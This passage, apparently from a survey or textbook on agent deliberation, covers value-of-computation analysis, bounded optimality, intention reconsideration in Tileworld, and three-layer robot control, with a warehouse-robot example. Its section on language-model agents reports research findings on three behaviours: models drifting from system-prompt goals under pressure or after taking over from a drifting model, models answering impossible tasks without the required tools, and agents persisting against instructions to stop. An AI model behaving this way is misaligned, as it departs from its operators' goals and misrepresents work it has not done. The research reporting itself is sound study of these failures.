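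Dean and Boddy list eight assumptions behind their 1988 analysis and think several are easy to relax, such as the assumption that events happen exactly when the agent expects them. Two others cause more trouble for the warehouse robot. The analysis values each of the agent's responses separately and adds up the results, so it can't represent the battery charge the robot might save by cleaning the spill on its way past. It also assumes more deliberation never makes an answer worse, which can be false when the world changes in the meantime, as it did at 14:01.

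### The value of one more computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took a different approach, which Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe in detail. At every moment the agent has a default action, α, which is the best one it has found so far. It can carry out α or run a computation S that may lead it to a different action, α_S. The net value of the computation is

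V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|),

where U is the value of an action if the agent takes it immediately, |S| is the length of the computation and TC is the cost of that much delay. The agent runs whichever computation has the highest expected net value. When none has a positive expected value, it carries out α.

The robot can measure value in minutes. Its default action is to set off through aisle 4. Suppose three more minutes of planning have a 30% chance of finding a route that saves 8 minutes. The expected gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 minutes and the planning takes 3, so the net value is −0.6 and the robot should set off. If the same planning took one minute, its net value would be 2.4 − 1 = +1.4, and the robot should keep planning.

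The search can't make the route worse, because in the other 70% of cases the robot keeps its default. If u₁ to uₙ are the estimated values of the available actions after the computation, and α is the default action, the expected gain is E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] − E[u_α]. A computation that is certain not to change the choice therefore has no value, however much the agent learns from it.

The details of the search matter when the numbers are this close. If the robot could stop as soon as it found the better route, and was equally likely to find it at any point in the three minutes, the search would take 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.55 minutes on average. Setting off would still be the better choice, but only slightly.

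The example also treats every minute of delay as equally bad. This is reasonable until 14:20, the latest the robot can leave and still finish by 15:00. After that, each minute of delay makes the last pallet later, and the customer may care about this far more than about anything else the robot could do with that minute.

A full calculation would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow the present one. Russell and Wefald avoided this with two simplifications. The agent considers only single steps of computation (the meta-greedy assumption), and it values each step as if it would act immediately afterwards (the single-step assumption). Both work if each further step brings less benefit than the one before and the loss from delay is at least as large, because then once one step isn't worthwhile, no later one is.

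Single-step estimates fail when thinking helps only after several steps. Suppose aisle 5 has a shutter that is open half the time. The robot needs one minute to find out whether it is open and another to work out a route through it, which would save 8 minutes. Finding out about the shutter doesn't by itself change what the robot does next, so the single-step value of that minute is −1 and the robot sets off. But if it also planned the route whenever the shutter was open, it would save 4 minutes on average and spend an average of 1.5 minutes deliberating.

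Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. An estimate based on a flawed assumption can evidently still guide a search better than no estimate.

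Schut and Wooldridge point out that these methods all divide time among events the agent already knows about, so they can't easily handle news that arrives while the agent is deliberating. The methods also need probabilities, which usually come from records of past computations. The robot's figure of 30% might come from a hundred earlier searches, and it could be badly wrong on the first day after somebody moves the shelves.

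### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the program that makes the decisions instead of each decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it is meant for. In symbols,

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average value of what happens when M runs l in them. The cost of thinking needs no separate term, because a program that thinks for too long acts late and gets a lower value.

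Suppose the three-minute search comes up on 100 jobs. On 20 of them, recent changes to the shelves make a quicker route likely, and the search succeeds 90% of the time. On the other 80 it succeeds 15% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the designer can now compare several programs:

| Program | Minutes saved over 100 jobs |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0 |
| Always search | −60 |
| Spend 6 seconds recognizing the promising jobs, and search only on those | 74 |
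| Spend 1 minute recognizing them, and search only on those | −16 |

Searching on the 20 promising jobs saves 84 minutes in total. A quick test takes 10 minutes of that saving, while a slow one takes 100 minutes. Both tests lead to the same choices, but the slow one takes more time than the searches save, so the robot would do better to set off without any test than to use it.

Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best in some simple settings. They consider an agent with a fixed set of decision procedures, each with a known quality q and running time t. With a fixed deadline, the agent should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the value of a decision falls by c per unit of time, it should run the procedure with the highest q − ct.

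The choice is more complicated when the deadline is uncertain, as it is for a mail-sorting machine that must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In one example, the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 10 seconds. Running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the 0.7 procedure gives 0.21, because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. Running only the 0.5 procedure also gives 0.25, so the machine can reach the highest expected value without the 0.7 procedure.

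Bounded optimality stops the regress by moving the hard thinking to the designer, who does it once for many jobs. Schut and Wooldridge note that finding a bounded optimal program can still be very hard, even for an agent that moves tiles around a grid. The result also depends on the designer's assumptions about the jobs the robot will meet. Even with the best program, the robot will sometimes set off without searching when a search would have found a shortcut, so an engineer who changed the program every time this happened would probably make it worse.

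### Sharing planning time in flight

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, had to divide its planning time while an aircraft was in the air. Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach tested it on simulated uncrewed aircraft in *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (2003). Each mission had four phases: takeoff, ingress (the flight towards the target area), attack and egress (the flight out). One module built a plan for each phase. Another, the Adaptive Mission Planner, decided which phase to work on next and how many threats and goals the new plan should cover. Plans that covered more took longer to build, and there wasn't enough time to cover everything.

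Calculating the best schedule would have taken far too long, so Musliner and colleagues used a greedy approximation that looked one step ahead and picked the planning task that most increased the expected value of the mission. A second version gave less weight to later benefits. They compared both with a manager that always chose the task with the shortest expected planning time.

The aircraft flew the same mission. Reaching the ingress phase was worth 20 points, each later phase change 4, and each of two targets 200. They took off as soon as they had a simple takeoff plan, which took under a second, and planned everything else on the way. One radar-guided missile attacked during ingress and another during the attack phase.

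| Manager | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortest task first | Survived both missiles but had no plan for either target when it was needed |
| Greedy | Survived the first missile; the second destroyed it |
| Discounted greedy | Survived both missiles, destroyed both targets and earned the maximum score |

The shortest-first manager sometimes replaced a valuable plan with a worse one because planning time was its only measure of value. The greedy manager had ample time to prepare for the second missile but spent it on the target in the egress phase, which was worth more points. It did not account for the later phase being able to wait. Discounting corrected this with little extra computation. For the same reason, the warehouse robot should settle the route for its first pallet before it improves the route for the fourth.

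Musliner and colleagues designed this single mission to show how much the choice of manager could matter, so it illustrates how each manager fails but not how often. In earlier experiments on a simpler model, where they could calculate the best schedule for comparison, they had also found that the discounted version performed well with very little computation.

### Thinking budgets in language-model agents

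A language-model agent deliberates mostly by generating text before it acts, so a designer can give it a thinking budget, such as a maximum number of tokens, or choose between settings such as low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning usually helps if the environment doesn't change while the model is thinking. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, measured what happens when the environment does change. They tested 12 models on 50 web and game tasks, including bidding in a live auction and steering a snake towards apples. For six of the models, they also varied how time passed. The environment either paused while the model was thinking, ran in real time, or advanced by one second for every 64 tokens the model generated. The last option removed the effect of server speed.

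| Model | How time passed | Success, low effort | Success, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By tokens | 44% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | By tokens | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real time | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Real time | 6% | 8% |

Higher effort helped all six models when the clock was paused, but it helped some and harmed others when the clock was running. The smaller differences may be chance, since a fall from 16% to 8% is only four tasks out of 50. The clock itself had a much clearer effect. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70% of tasks with the clock paused and 14% in real time.

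An automated judge attributed 19% of the real-time failures to models that did not adapt their reasoning to the time available. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the 10-second limit for a move but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.52 seconds. Models with a fixed, low level of effort rarely failed in this way, but they were the most likely to act when they should have waited, or the reverse.

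An agent may be able to learn how much to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake while the game kept moving. In the hardest condition, the game advanced after every 50 tokens, roughly the length of two sentences. On the versions of Snake used in training, an agent trained with the game paused earned an average reward of 0.02 in that condition. Training with the clock running raised this to 0.55, also showing the agent new observations in the middle of its reasoning raised it to 0.60, and adding a gradual increase in time pressure during training raised it to 0.85. The full method reached only 0.60 on an unfamiliar version of the game, so part of what the agent learned was specific to the games it had practised.

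A designer can also combine a fast process with a slow one. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that such an agent, AgileThinker, outperformed purely fast and purely slow agents as tasks became harder and time shorter. Schneider and colleagues built a version of AgileThinker on their own small model, which they had trained with the game paused. It earned an average of 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for the agent trained under time pressure, so combining the two processes apparently can't make up for a lack of that training.

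Too much planning can do harm even when there is no time pressure. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) weigh the expected benefit of a new plan over the existing one against the tokens it uses and the delay and instability it causes. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never, in a maze-like puzzle and in Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. The environments waited for the agent, so delay can't explain why constant planning did worse. They attribute it to instability, the tendency of an agent that keeps replanning to retrace its steps and switch between subgoals.

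They then trained a smaller Llama model to decide when to plan. They first trained it on examples in which a larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for the tokens it used on plans. The model learned to make a plan, carry it out and replan when necessary, and it outperformed a similarly trained agent that never planned.

Extra reasoning also achieves little when the agent lacks the information it needs, which probably explains why the critic's extra tokens were wasted in the October 2026 study.

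### Splitting the budget among the four jobs

These experiments varied the total amount or the timing of reasoning, but not how it was divided among proposing goals, vetting them, planning and reviewing plans. Deliberation scheduling suggests giving the next minute to whichever job is expected to benefit most, as a starting point.

Suppose that 10% of the robot's plans are bad, that carrying out a bad plan wastes 20 minutes, and that a 30-second review catches 80% of bad plans. Ignoring the good plans it wrongly rejects, the review saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes on average. That is 3.2 minutes saved per minute of review, compared with 0.8 per minute for the three-minute route search, so the robot should review the plan it has before looking for a better one. The first review misses bad plans amounting to 2% of all plans. A second, independent review would catch 80% of those and save only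 0.32 minutes on average, less than the half minute it takes. It becomes worthwhile if a bad plan wastes more than about 31 minutes. If a bad plan could injure somebody, the designer should require the second review even if it takes more time than it saves, because time saved doesn't account for the injury.

Before planning starts, the designer should also reserve time for review, because a planner that keeps improving its route could otherwise use all the available time. For a 30-second review to finish by 14:20, planning has to stop by 14:19:30, or earlier to leave a margin for a slow trip.

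Vetting often takes little time. Adding up battery units takes almost none, and if two goals are worth about the same, the robot loses little by picking either. Longer deliberation is worthwhile when the robot doesn't know which goal is better and the wrong choice could be much worse. For example, if the robot can't tell whether the liquid in aisle 3 is water or oil, spending a minute finding out could change what it does.

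The calculation doesn't fit goal proposal well, because the agent can't estimate the value of a goal it hasn't thought of. It is safer to reserve a small fixed share of deliberation time for the proposer and let the attention threshold limit how many of its proposals use up time later.

The robot can do some of its planning while it drives, as Boddy and Dean's courier did. If the processor is free during the first ten-minute trip, the three-minute search no longer delays anything. A better route would then help with only three of the four pallets, so the expected gain falls from 2.4 minutes to 1.8. The search is still worth doing at 14:03, although it wasn't worth waiting for at 14:02.

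## Deciding when to reconsider

The warehouse robot sets off for the first pallet at 14:02, having decided what to do and how to do it. During the 40-minute job, aisle 4 may close, the customer may cancel, or the battery may drain faster than planned. Reconsideration means deciding again whether to keep an existing intention. Without it, the robot would keep carrying pallets for a customer who no longer wanted them. But if the robot reconsidered after every sensor reading, its intentions would save it no deliberation.

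Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Suppose a person has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, then hears that a favourite artist will be playing near home. She may reconsider the trip and still choose New York. She has to revise her other plans, by cancelling the hotel and selling her tickets, only if she chooses the concert.

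### The filter override

In the 1988 architecture, the filter override runs alongside the compatibility filter and contains the conditions under which an option deserves attention despite conflicting with existing plans. If a blocked option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the intended action it conflicts with, and may well decide to keep the intention. If the option meets none, the agent does not deliberate about it.

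Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it does not. Either behavior can turn out well or badly. In their example, Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, has to fix a faulty terminal display. She assumes that the picture tube has burned out, decides to replace it and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | Did she reconsider? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Was deliberation worth its cost? |
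|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Yes, she turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube can be repaired | Yes | Yes, repair is slightly better | No, she could have replaced it and moved on |
| The old tube can be repaired, but will probably fail again soon | Yes | No | No |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, but hers is better | No | No | It would not have been |
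| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | Yes | It would have been |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work | No | Yes | It would not have been |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault. Deliberating and then switching tubes would have left her worse off overall than carrying on.

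Deliberation can be useful even when it leaves the original intention in place, although the table classes it as wasted in that case. When the robot weighs cleaning the spill in aisle 3 against delivering, it keeps the delivery, but the deliberation can also lead it to schedule the cleaning and request a warning sign. A designer who judges an override only by how often it changes the agent's intention would miss these benefits.

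### Why no rule avoids every mistake

An ideal override would trigger exactly when deliberation would produce a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues hold that no architecture can guarantee this. They add that, oddly, an agent with such an override could skip deliberation and adopt the new option whenever the override triggered. Cariani points out that an override, like the compatibility filter, has to take less computation than deliberation, so it leaves out some of what deliberation would consider and will sometimes be wrong.

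A designer can still choose which mistakes are more common. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one. This will save many tubes, but she will also waste time on old tubes that are about to fail. If the available tubes hardly differ, she should ignore spares, though she will occasionally miss one worth using. Adjusting either rule to prevent its mistakes makes the opposite mistakes more likely.

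The warehouse robot has the same problem with its battery. Suppose again that the pallets are heavy and each trip takes 6.6 units of charge. The robot could recharge before bringing the fourth pallet, but this conflicts with its plan to bring all four in a row. A simple override lets the robot consider recharging anyway when the battery has fallen a set amount below the forecast. The times below leave out the trips to and from the charger.

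| Shortfall that triggers the override | When it triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 14:12, after one pallet | The robot can bring two more, recharge, and deliver the last at about 14:57. On other days, small errors in the battery reading will trigger the override for no reason. |
| 1 unit | 14:22, after two pallets | The robot can still bring one more, recharge, and deliver the last at about 14:57. |
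| 2 units | 14:42, after four pallets | All the pallets are at the dock, but the robot has 3.6 units left and needs 4 to reach the charger. |

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier to trigger after too many missed opportunities. The agent can easily count fruitless deliberations, but to find missed opportunities it would have to review a sample of the options it had blocked, perhaps during a quiet period.

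### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends on how fast its world changes and how long it takes to think. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to study such questions by experiment. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes appear and old ones disappear.

In their version of the filter override, a new hole triggers deliberation if it is worth more than v points above the current target. Deliberation can take more into account. Cariani describes one of their formulas, which gives a hole h the likely value

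LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ)),

where a is the agent and the tᵢ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. Suppose v is 2 and each hole needs one tile:

| Hole | Score | Distance from agent | Distance from tile | Triggers override? | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 6 | 4 | 1 | – | 1.0 |
| New hole far away | 9 | 10 | 4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| New hole nearby | 7 | 1 | 1 | No | 2.3 |

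The override makes the agent deliberate about the distant hole, which it then rejects, and blocks the nearby hole, which it would have chosen.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler Tileworld without tiles, in which an agent scored by reaching a hole. The agents always knew where the holes were and planned a route to one hole at a time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and compared agents that replanned after every step, after four steps, or only after finishing the plan.

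Bold agents, which finished the whole plan, did best when planning took a long time. Cautious agents caught up when planning took little time and the world changed fast. Kinny and Georgeff then made agents replan when their target disappeared, and with this rule the bold agents did best throughout. The rule takes very little computation and stops a bold agent from walking all the way to a hole that no longer exists. The warehouse robot could similarly stay committed to its delivery and reconsider if the customer cancels, instead of checking every few minutes whether the delivery still makes sense.

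In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack and her colleagues repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The original gave agents little to deliberate about, so the researchers added fuel, a place to refuel, stockpiles to build and tiles of different shapes. They tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

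Commitment helped, up to a limit. The table compares the most and least committed agents at five of the rates. A larger t value is stronger evidence that the most committed agent did better.

| Rate of change | t value | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | No |
| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.71 | No |

The difference was significant at all rates except the slowest and fastest, and commitment helped most at intermediate rates. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is usually time to consider them, so filtering saves little. It saves more as the world speeds up, but missed opportunities also become more serious, because the agent can complete a smaller share of its possible tasks. At the highest rate, both agents did so badly that their results hardly differed.

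Both studies support committing to plans, but they differ on worlds that change quickly. Kinny and Georgeff found conditions there that suited cautious agents, while Pollack found that commitment never did harm within the range she tested. One likely reason is that her agents had more to deliberate about, so caution took more time. Her committed agents also had a filter override, which let them respond to important changes. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents with the rule about vanished targets were similar in this respect, and they also did well at every speed.

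### Letting the agent choose its policy

The designer fixed the policy in advance in all of these experiments. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), let the agent decide at each step whether to deliberate or act. They treat deliberation as one more action and, following Russell and Wefald, compare its estimated value with that of the next step in the plan. In the simplified Tileworld, the agent keeps going if

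distance to its target < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes,

and deliberates otherwise. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole might be. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the target is 4 steps away. If the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, the right-hand side is 5 and it keeps going. With three new holes it is about 3.3, so the agent deliberates. The agent does not see the new holes before deliberating, but estimates their number from how fast the world changes.

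The tests used a 20-by-20 grid and 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for each step of the agent, and the cautious agent did better at faster rates. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance was hurt most, and the adaptive and bold agents scored about the same. But the adaptive agent moved much less, which would matter to a robot with 2 spare units of charge.

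The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it benefits from replanning sooner. Their general theory includes the time that the new planning will take, but their Tileworld rule leaves it out. The agent may therefore have reconsidered too often when planning was slow, which could be why it lost its lead over the bold agent. The adaptive agent also relied on the designer to supply accurate, unchanging figures for how often holes appeared.

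Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, compared this agent with one that followed a policy, which specifies an action for every possible state. An agent with an optimal policy would never need to reconsider, because the policy would already cover every change. But an n-by-n grid has n²·2^(n²) states, or about a million for a 4-by-4 grid and more than 10¹⁶ for a 7-by-7 grid. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes.

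The best approximation beat the adaptive agent on the 7-by-7 grid even when the adaptive agent's planning took no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the adaptive agent was far better in slow worlds and at least as good in fast ones. These preliminary results suggest that intentions are most useful when the world is too large for a designer to work out every response in advance.

### Cariani's objection and alternative

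Schut and Wooldridge present their rule as a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Cariani doubts that its two estimates are good, since they ignore how many points the holes are worth and whether a new hole is close to the agent. He also questions the label, because the rule compares two facts about the grid and nothing in it seems to concern the agent's own thinking. It counts as metareasoning only in a weak sense that covers anything that starts or stops deliberation. Calling it metareasoning in that sense explains little and gives no reason why the decision to deliberate should itself resemble deliberation. Bratman thought that people usually reconsider out of habit, without reflecting on whether to do so, and that this is rational if the habits are reasonable to have.

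The objection doesn't change how well the adaptive agent performed, but it suggests a simpler design. If some easily observed fact predicts well enough when deliberation will help, the agent doesn't need to estimate the value of deliberating.

Cariani first considers comparing how desirable the old and new options are overall, but this would take almost as much computation as deliberating. He proposes comparing them on single factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost, which he calls known determinants of desirability. A new option o triggers the override if, for at least one such factor dᵢ,

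dᵢ(o) − dᵢ(current option) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only factor. Adding distance, with a threshold of two steps, would let through the nearby hole that their rule blocked. The warehouse robot could use minutes saved as a factor, with a threshold of 5. If the shutter in aisle 5 opened and a route through it would save 8 minutes, the robot would deliberate about the route without first working out its other effects.

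Comparing one factor at a time can miss improvements that are spread across several factors. If the thresholds are 5 minutes and 3 battery units, a route that saves 4 minutes and 2 units will not trigger the override, although it may be a clear improvement.

Cariani also compares an option only with an intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If cleaning the spill answers the question "what should be done about aisle 3?", for which the robot has no intention yet, the override would not compare it with the delivery. Cariani expects new questions to reach deliberation in the ordinary way, but his formal sketch limits ordinary options to those that help carry out existing intentions. The designer would have to give the robot a standing intention to keep the floors safe, or treat both jobs as answers to a broader question about how to use the battery. Cariani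 has not tested the proposal in simulations but calls for such tests.

### Language-model agents that do not stop

Agents also differ in what makes them drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops it when success looks impossible, and an open-minded one also drops it when the goal no longer matters. Fan and Lan describe such rules as a remedy for both drifting away from a goal and deliberating about it endlessly. Many language-model agents have no explicit rule like this, and recent experiments have found agents that persist too long as well as agents that drift.

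Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested persistence on tasks made impossible by missing tools. They chose tasks that three strong models could all complete, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, which produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible with the remaining tools. The agents had instructions to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it was not.

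The nine models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, averaged over the four sources of tasks. GPT-5.5 did best and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did worst. Runs that continued and then failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. In some cases, the model may have continued because it remembered the answer from its training data. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task, and in 91 it had answered without calling any of the required tools.

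A separate planner helped a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued in 57.8% of cases alone, but in only 2.6% or 4.1% when it planned and another model carried out the plan. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the rate was between 12.6% and 17.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before execution starts, which exposes the missing tool. As with plan review, designers also have to measure the opposite mistake, which here means stopping a task the agent could have completed.

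Agents also persist with individual steps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that 34.2% of actions were redundant and that agents often repeated failed actions despite feedback. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), models kept reasoning about number puzzles they could not solve, even when their instructions encouraged them to say so.

People also persist with failing projects, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations, including the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already invested. The fallacy does not seem to explain the behaviour of every language model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people.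 But the test prompt stated outright that continuing had poor prospects. A web agent has to notice this for itself, so it may struggle more to recognize failure than to abandon a failing plan.

Models also vary widely in how readily they abandon a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill nets and can abandon one for another. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as biased towards persisting as people, while other models were at the extremes.

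Telling a model to reconsider only when necessary may not work. When Paglieri and colleagues gave models such instructions, the models often planned either at every step or never. Reinforcement learning worked better, raising the share of plans a model appropriately discarded from 35% to 41% and the share it completed from 16% to 20%.

A designer can also put the trigger outside the model. The robot controller in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) calculates a "staleness score", which measures how much the situation has changed since the model made its plan. When the score reaches a threshold, the controller prompts the model for a new plan. Such a score works well only if it weights each kind of change correctly. For the warehouse robot, a closed aisle on its route should count for much more than ten moved boxes elsewhere.

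*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an "aggressive" agent that fills gaps in its knowledge with assumptions and replans only when the environment rejects an action. The agent can therefore detect that an action is impossible, but not that it is pointless. For example, a robot can still deliver an order that has been cancelled.

### Language-model agents that drift

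An agent can also change its goal without deciding to. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged them to pursue the opposite goal but didn't order them to change.

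Arike and colleagues measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximize profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

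*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, all of which resisted the pressure almost completely over 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Arike and colleagues had already found signs that models increasingly continue the pattern of earlier actions as the record grows longer, and this result is consistent with that.

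In another test by Menon and colleagues, the fund's goal was to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then to maximize profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund until ten steps after the switch, when a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old environmental shares. A robot would make the same mistake if it accepted a new delivery but kept some of its battery reserved for a cancelled one.

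Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal much better when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve it. The effect also depended on the task, and in a simulated emergency room most models recovered from a drifting predecessor. The assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, and drifting meant giving priority to the sickest, so a low drift score does not necessarily show good judgment. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

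These results support keeping a commitment in a separate record instead of relying on the model to infer it from a long history. Fan and Lan want such a record to state why the commitment is still active and which events should change or end it. If a second robot took over the delivery at 14:22, it would need a record showing that two pallets were already at the dock, that two more were due by 15:00, and that it should stop if the customer cancelled. It would also need the current battery reading, but not a full transcript of the first robot's reasoning.

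## Running the parts at the same time

In most of the examples so far, the robot's parts take turns. The sensors collect data, the planner makes a plan, the reviewer checks it, and then the robot moves. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls this kind of arrangement sense-plan-act and describes it as the dominant view of robot control in the mid-1980s. Information flows in one direction, from the sensors to a model of the world, then to the planner, then to the motors.

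The arrangement has two weaknesses. A plan can be out of date when it arrives, as with the ninety-second planner described earlier. And if one step turns out differently than the planner expected, the robot carries on with later steps that no longer suit the situation. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which the robot takes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press its emergency stop.

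How much this matters depends on how fast the world changes compared with the planner. Suppose the warehouse robot again needs 90 seconds to plan a route, and changes that affect the route happen at random:

| Average time between changes | Chance that a plan is out of date on arrival |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 3 minutes | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 95% |

In the last case, a robot that started again whenever its plan was out of date would need about 20 attempts, or half an hour, to get one that was still current.

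Under asynchronous control, the parts of an agent run without waiting for each other at every step. The robot can keep steering, watch for obstacles and take in new reports while the planner works, although the planner is no faster and its plans go out of date just as often. The designer also has to deal with parts that choose conflicting actions or work from different information about the warehouse.

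### Three-layer robots

Rodney Brooks's reactive robots had no plans, so they could not act on out-of-date ones. They were fast, but Gat thinks Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, marked the limit of the approach. There is no record that Herbert ever completed the whole task without a fault. A later robot, Tooth, had a different layered design and collected foam cups very reliably, but giving it another task meant rewriting its program.

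Around 1990, at least three research groups responded by adding a planner to a reactive robot and putting a third part between them. Gat's version, ATLANTIS, has these layers, which run as separate processes:

- The controller connects sensors to motors in fast loops, such as following a wall. It stores as little as possible, and most of what it does store expires after a short, fixed time.
- The sequencer chooses which loop the controller runs, and with what settings. It remembers what has happened so far but does no searching or predicting.
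- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning. The sequencer may change the robot's behaviour several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

The designs differ in which layer is in charge. In 3T, another three-layer architecture, the deliberator produces a plan and the sequencer carries it out. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the task and calls the deliberator when it needs a route or some other answer. The warehouse robot could use either design, but a late answer does less harm in ATLANTIS because the sequencer requested it and can check whether it is still needed.

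The layers seldom compete for the motors because only the controller drives them. Gat's robot Alfred had a safety routine in its controller that ran all the time, whatever the other layers were doing:

```
if it hits something while moving forward:  back up slowly
else if it hits something while reversing:  stop
else if an obstacle is very close:          stop
else if an obstacle is fairly close:        slow down
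else:                                       speed up gradually
```

Alfred's sonar sometimes missed obstacles, so the robot slowed down after a single reading of an obstacle but sped up again only after a series of clear readings. If an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing between left and right, so the sequencer made that choice. Gat would also have preferred to put the response to collisions in the sequencer, but he put it in the controller because the motors kept straining against the obstacle until the robot backed away.

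At a 1993 robot contest, Alfred came second in an event about escaping from an office. It was also the only robot to finish an event that required working out where it was in a maze and delivering coffee. One person wrote all the contest code in three days, and the deliberator used only simple exhaustive searches. This is decent evidence that a good sequencer can make up for a modest planner, at least in a small maze with an accurate map. Gat bases the three-layer division on experience with robots and their algorithms, not on theory. He notes that a fast enough planner could go straight into the controller, though nobody had managed to build one for realistic surroundings.

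### TouringMachines

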